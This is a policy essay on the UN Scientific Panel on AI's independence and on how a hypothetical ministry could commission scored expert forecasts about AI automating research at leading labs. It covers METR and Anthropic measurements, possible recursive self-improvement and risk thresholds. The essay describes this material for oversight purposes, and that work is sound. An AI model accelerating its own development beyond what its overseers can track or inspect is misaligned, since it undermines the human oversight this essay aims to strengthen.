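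A panel's authority can also make its findings sound more certain than they are. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, says in the press release for the panel's July report (2026) that AI can displace workers and widen inequality where institutions and skills are lacking, and that these realities are now "independently verified". The panel had spent three months reviewing other people's research and had verified nothing itself. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel says that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on the labour market.

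### The dispute over members' interests

If a panel's value lies in its authority, doubts about its independence do more damage than they would to a group of scored forecasters. Tucker and colleagues raised such doubts within days of the July report. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund), but it doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it had published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They also disclose that one of them sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher discloses that it has received money from Omidyar.

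On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleged that the supposedly independent panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

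That acknowledgement need not mean that the UN broke its own rules, because a conflict can exist and still be properly managed. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl reports that the UN assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including having members stand aside from some matters. Outsiders have to take this on trust, however, and there is no sign that the UN has changed the panel's rules since September or published the declarations.

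The UN panel could adopt other bodies' practices for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel's approach seems closest to the IPCC's, but it has no standing committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have avoided many of these questions by barring anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee and allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The panel would then have lost some of the few members who may have seen unreleased models.

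It isn't clear which way ties to funders would push the panel. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a mild report, while one who pays for research on AI's dangers might prefer an alarming one, and the same donor can have both interests. Tucker and colleagues suspect a tilt towards alarm. They find that the July report emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel never explains how it chose its priorities, but they don't accuse anyone of bad faith.

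The UN also has its own interests. The July report makes no policy recommendations, which Mila describes as a way to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. Yet the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. According to Oweke, governments did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy agenda, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. The UN replies that the panel's drafting staff answer to the panel on substance.

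Readers have to rely heavily on the panel's independence because they have little else to judge the panel by. If each member had given probabilities for a few checkable events, readers could see whether members with ties to AI companies or their funders answered differently from the rest. Because the panel issued a joint text with no dates, critics can only ask who funded it.

Publishing declarations would also do nothing about the overlap between panels. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl makes no allegation against him, but asks whether any institution checks how such roles interact. The UN panel's report cites the Safety Report at least six times, including for the claim that AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics earlier than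 many experts had predicted. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents may think it represents two independent opinions when it is closer to one.

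## How a government could commission a judgment about advanced AI

Suppose that in January 2027 a science ministry must decide whether to set up a team of inspectors to check how AI companies use AI to build better AI. Hiring and training them would take about 18 months. The minister asks whether AI systems will be doing most of the research at a leading AI laboratory by the end of 2028, because she wants the inspectors working before that happens. The ministry and its forecasters are invented, but the studies and measurements they draw on are real.

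### Breaking the question into parts

The ministry needs to define "most of the research" before it sends out the question, because the phrase could mean most kinds of task or most working hours. If AI takes over six of ten kinds of task, but those six used to fill only a fifth of the staff's time, it does 60% of the research measured by kinds of task and 20% measured by hours.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) already provides a scale for "doing" the research. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and scores each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

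Anthropic has applied this scale to its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 types. It used its model Claude to investigate how much of the work AI did in each type, and a separate Claude model to assign the levels. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it at level 5.

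Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures, from researchers' use of time to the number of human staff, and argue that no single one is enough. The ministry appoints a committee of six, which replaces the minister's question with these:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Share of work | Will AI lead at least half of the research at one of three named companies by the end of 2027? By the end of 2028? |
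| Independence | Will AI do at least a tenth of the research at one of them at level 5 by the end of 2028? |
| Pace | Will one of them be improving its models at least three times as fast in 2028 as between March 2024 and October 2025? |
| Staff | Will one of them employ fewer human researchers at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026? |
| Consequences | If AI leads half of the research at one of them by the end of 2027, will that company reach the threefold pace in 2028? |

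The last question is conditional, and a condition is useful only if learning that it had come true would change people's minds. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which reports the pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a poor condition. The forecasters had to assume that AI had beaten humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Both groups thought this would tell them little, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

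### Writing the resolution criteria

The criterion for the first question might read: "The answer is yes if evaluators who are independent of the company and have access to its work records report that, in the last three months of the year, AI systems led the kinds of task that took up at least half of its researchers' time in 2025. 'Led' means level 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale. If no such report appears within six months, three people named in advance will decide."

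Weighting tasks by the hours spent on them in 2025 stops a large number of trivial tasks from deciding the answer, though it ignores any kind of work that is new since then. The evaluators have to be independent because a company's own model is poor at estimating how much work it does. Such evaluators may soon exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

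The question about pace needs even more care, because the answer depends on how pace is calculated. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Unless the committee specifies the calculation in advance, whoever chooses the method in 2029 could determine the result.

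The committee should also put its questions to every forecaster in the same form. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for AGI, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a lot when the organisers asked for the year that matched a given probability instead of the probability for a given year. The ministry asks for probabilities by fixed dates so that it can score the forecasts.

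### Recruiting the forecasters

The ministry recruits 24 people: ten domain experts, eight forecasters with good records, and six sceptics who know the subject and have argued publicly that AI will not automate research soon. It advertises the places instead of relying on nominations, which tend to favour well-known people. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports that when participants in a study of forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef were asked to name experts, they named 85 men and 37 women.

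Everyone declares their employers, shares, grants and any public predictions they have made on the subject. A researcher who has told newspapers that automated research is decades away may find it as hard to change her mind as someone who owns shares. The ministry publishes the declarations. It also reports separate medians for people with and without a financial stake, if each group is large enough to hide individual answers.

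No one who helped write the questions may answer them. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes an exercise on an oyster parasite with a similar rule. Two international experts had helped write 15 Cooke-style test questions, so neither could join the panel of 18 experts.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The ministry collects the forecasts with the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each forecaster first studies the questions and answers them privately. A facilitator then shows each group its members' answers anonymously, and the group discusses the evidence and what the questions mean. Each person then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically rather than asking the group to agree, as many committees would.

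For a probability, each person gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best estimate. For a quantity, they also say how likely the range is to contain the true value. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company will be improving its models 2.5 times as fast as before, with a range of 2 to 3.5, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare it with other people's ranges, the facilitator stretches each side by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of about 1.8 to 3.8. The forecaster can change the new range in the second round if it doesn't match what she believes. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that stating one's own confidence reduces overconfidence.

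The ministry divides its 24 forecasters into three groups of eight, because discussion works best with fewer than ten. One group's first estimates of the probability that AI will lead half of the research by the end of 2028 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90%. During the discussion, the two lowest forecasters realize they took "led" to mean that nobody approves the results, and they raise their estimates to 45% and 50%. The three highest lower theirs to 70%, 80% and 80% after hearing how much time researchers spend deciding which experiments to run. The median is still 60%, but the range has halved from 80 percentage points to 40. The narrowing is an improvement here because part of the original disagreement was only about the question's wording.

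Real forecasters make similar mistakes. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them 14 questions about future conditions on the reef. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count in each two-minute survey of one reef. One participant answered 60, then looked at the data again during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The result was 0.14. Although the agencies that collect the data had checked the questions beforehand, two were ambiguous enough to cause large differences in the answers. Another, about stranded turtles, couldn't be scored because the reporting method changed during the study.

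Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the IDEA protocol also helped people predict accurately which research findings would replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it did well against prediction markets in early studies. But Hemming's team included people who had helped develop the protocol, and the reef questions concerned well-monitored quantities only a few months ahead. These results are a good reason to use IDEA to collect forecasts about AI, though those forecasts may not be as accurate.

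The last step, combining the answers, is the easiest to change. IDEA's developers recommend averaging everyone's lower, best and upper figures, but *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* describes the evidence for this as mixed and offers combining whole distributions as an alternative. The ministry chooses its method before it sees any answers.

### Comparing the forecasts with a trend

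The ministry's staff calculate a trend baseline separately and show it to the forecasters only after their first answers, so that nobody anchors on it. If February's figure is taken as 1%, the share of research that Claude led rose by 25 percentage points in six months. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027. A straight line through their log-odds reaches it in October 2026, before the ministry asked its question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

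All these dates are well before the end of 2028, so a median forecast of 60% needs an explanation. Outside evaluators might give lower ratings than Claude did, or the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. Companies might also agree to slow down, in which case Anthropic expects its figures to change. If the forecasters give no written reasons like these, the ministry should suspect that they are being too cautious.

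Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress, although two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 2 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

### Publishing, scoring and asking again

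The ministry publishes all 24 final forecasts anonymously, along with the trend and the best reasons on each side. Its summary might read: "Half of the forecasters put the chance at 60% or more. The lowest forecasts mostly come from people who expect researchers to keep control of which experiments to run, while the highest come from people who expect the trend of 2026 to continue." Readers who disagree can see which assumption to dispute.

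It also announces that the national audit office, which has no stake in the result, will score the 2027 questions in mid-2028 and the rest in mid-2029. The early scores will arrive while the minister can still act on them. They will show whether the panel's forecasts have been consistently too low or too high, though not who is right about 2028.

The panel answers again every six months, and within a month of any major report by the outside evaluators. A ministry that asked only once would miss changes in opinion. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question after nine months, for example, estimates had risen. Estimates can also shift because some panelists drop out, so the ministry should report the change among people who answered both times.

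### The European Food Safety Authority's rules

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has already written detailed rules for this kind of work in its 278-page *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). EFSA assesses risks in food and animal feed for the European Union, often without enough data. AgroPages' *EFSA Publishes Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2014) explains that EFSA turned to formal methods because unaided expert judgement is often biased.

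The process begins with defining the problem. The organisers then choose the experts and the method, collect the judgements and document what they did. The guidance makes particular people responsible for each stage and describes three protocols in detail: one in which a facilitator helps experts reach a shared judgement, Cooke's method, and a form of Delphi. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) summarises the definition behind the guidance as a systematic, documented and reviewable process in which groups of experts must give their answers as probability distributions, so a paragraph agreed by a committee would not qualify.

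A draft of EFSA's guidance on uncertainty, intended to cover all areas of its work, required every assessment to state which outcomes are possible and how probable they are, but left the choice of method open. EFSA's criteria for choosing panel members include scientific excellence, experience in risk assessment and a balance of skills.

After publishing its guidance, EFSA commissioned Hart, O'Hagan and colleagues to teach its staff and scientists how to manage the process (*Training Course on Steering an Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). Ten years after the guidance appeared, EFSA was still paying outside specialists for training. A ministry that adopts a protocol will likewise need people who know how to run it. The training shows that EFSA meant its rules to be used, but not that they made its assessments more accurate. The ministry could test accuracy more easily than EFSA can, because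 its questions have set resolution dates.

### Who sets the questions and who answers them

In this commission, a committee sets the questions and interprets the answers, while a separate panel of forecasters supplies the numbers. The main argument for dividing the work is that the two jobs need different people. Committee members know what the minister has the power to do and can defend an unwelcome answer in parliament. The forecasters need no political standing, and the committee can't negotiate over their numbers. This division would partly achieve the balance of legitimacy and credibility that Oweke wants.

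The arrangement suits broad, disputed questions that lead to a public decision, such as whether to create the inspectors. But the committee might avoid questions whose answers it would dislike, so the forecasters should be able to add questions and publish their answers without its permission. This would link the two groups more closely than in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers choose which forecasts to print.

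A forecasting panel could instead report directly to the ministry. This is faster, and if the questions stay the same, a change in the answers reflects a change in the forecasters' views. This arrangement suits narrow questions that the ministry will ask repeatedly, such as what share of research will be led by AI in six months. The answers to such questions don't need an eminent committee to explain them. But the panel would be little help to a minister who didn't yet know what to ask.

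The third option is for one body to do both jobs. People who examine the evidence are often the first to see that the question is wrong, and a single body can correct it at once. METR worked like this at Anthropic, where the same team analysed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and made the estimate. Participants in the bioengineering scan also proposed the issues they later scored. This arrangement fits new or secret subjects, where outsiders don't know enough to write good questions. However, the body could start to choose questions that favour its own views, so someone else should do the scoring.

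### Secret information

The ministry's forecasters will not know everything the companies know. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material.

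Public statements by companies are a poor substitute for a commissioned judgment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions could be honest, but someone who read only the public one might have guessed 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

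The ministry could give eight of its 24 forecasters security clearance. All 24 would first answer from public information. The eight would then see the confidential evidence and answer again, and the ministry would publish their new median but not the evidence. If their median rose from 60% to 80%, the minister would know that the confidential evidence had raised their estimate. Companies might object that even this reveals too much, and the ministry could partly meet that objection by publishing a wider range.

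This depends on companies sharing the evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government with no leading laboratory on its territory can't compel one to answer, but it could ask the embedded evaluators for their own probabilities on the same questions.

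### Cost, gaming and ministers who read 10% as "no"

If each of the 24 forecasters works for 20 hours at €150 an hour, their fees come to €72,000, which is small compared with the cost of a team of inspectors. Delay is a bigger problem. Hemming and colleagues worked remotely and took about five weeks from the opening teleconference to the last answers, but a first commission would probably take three months because the ministry would also have to recruit people and write the questions. Later rounds could take five weeks. Hiring a team of superforecasters instead would also take weeks, as Alexander notes. If the minister needs an answer sooner, the ministry can use AI forecasters and label the result provisional. The human panel should still follow, because the AI forecasters' good record is on more ordinary questions.

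Someone with a stake in the result could shift it much more by changing the question's wording than by giving a dishonest forecast. One person who believes 50% and answers 100% raises the mean of 24 forecasts by about two points, and may not move the median at all. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and did none of it at level 5, so a lobbyist who persuaded the committee to replace "led" with "did alone" could lower the forecast more than any dishonest panellist could. The committee should publish its drafts and the names of anyone who asked for changes. A company could also influence the result by classifying its own tasks generously or strictly, so the outside evaluators need to rate a random sample themselves.

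Questions about AI can also go out of date quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Questions about real work may stay useful longer than questions about tests, but not always. If AI leads half of a company's research by the spring of 2027, the first question will no longer be informative to the minister, and the committee should add more questions about level 5. It should keep some questions unchanged so that people can compare the answers over time. It should also score the forecasts on every question it has asked, including those it no longer finds interesting, so that it can't quietly drop the questions with poor forecasts.

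The last difficulty is that busy people tend to treat a 10% chance as no chance. EFSA wrote separate guidance for its communicators on how to express uncertainty, and a ministry needs something similar. It can start by asking the minister, before the forecasts arrive, what probability would be high enough to act on. Suppose the panel gives a 10% chance that AI will do a tenth of the research at level 5 by the end of 2028. Inspectors would cost €20 million, and the ministry thinks they would prevent €400 million of damage if that happened. Hiring them is then worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the ministry can tell the minister that the forecast is twice the threshold. The damage estimate matters as much as the forecast. If the inspectors would prevent only €150 million of damage, the threshold rises to about 13%, and a 10% chance is too low to justify hiring them.
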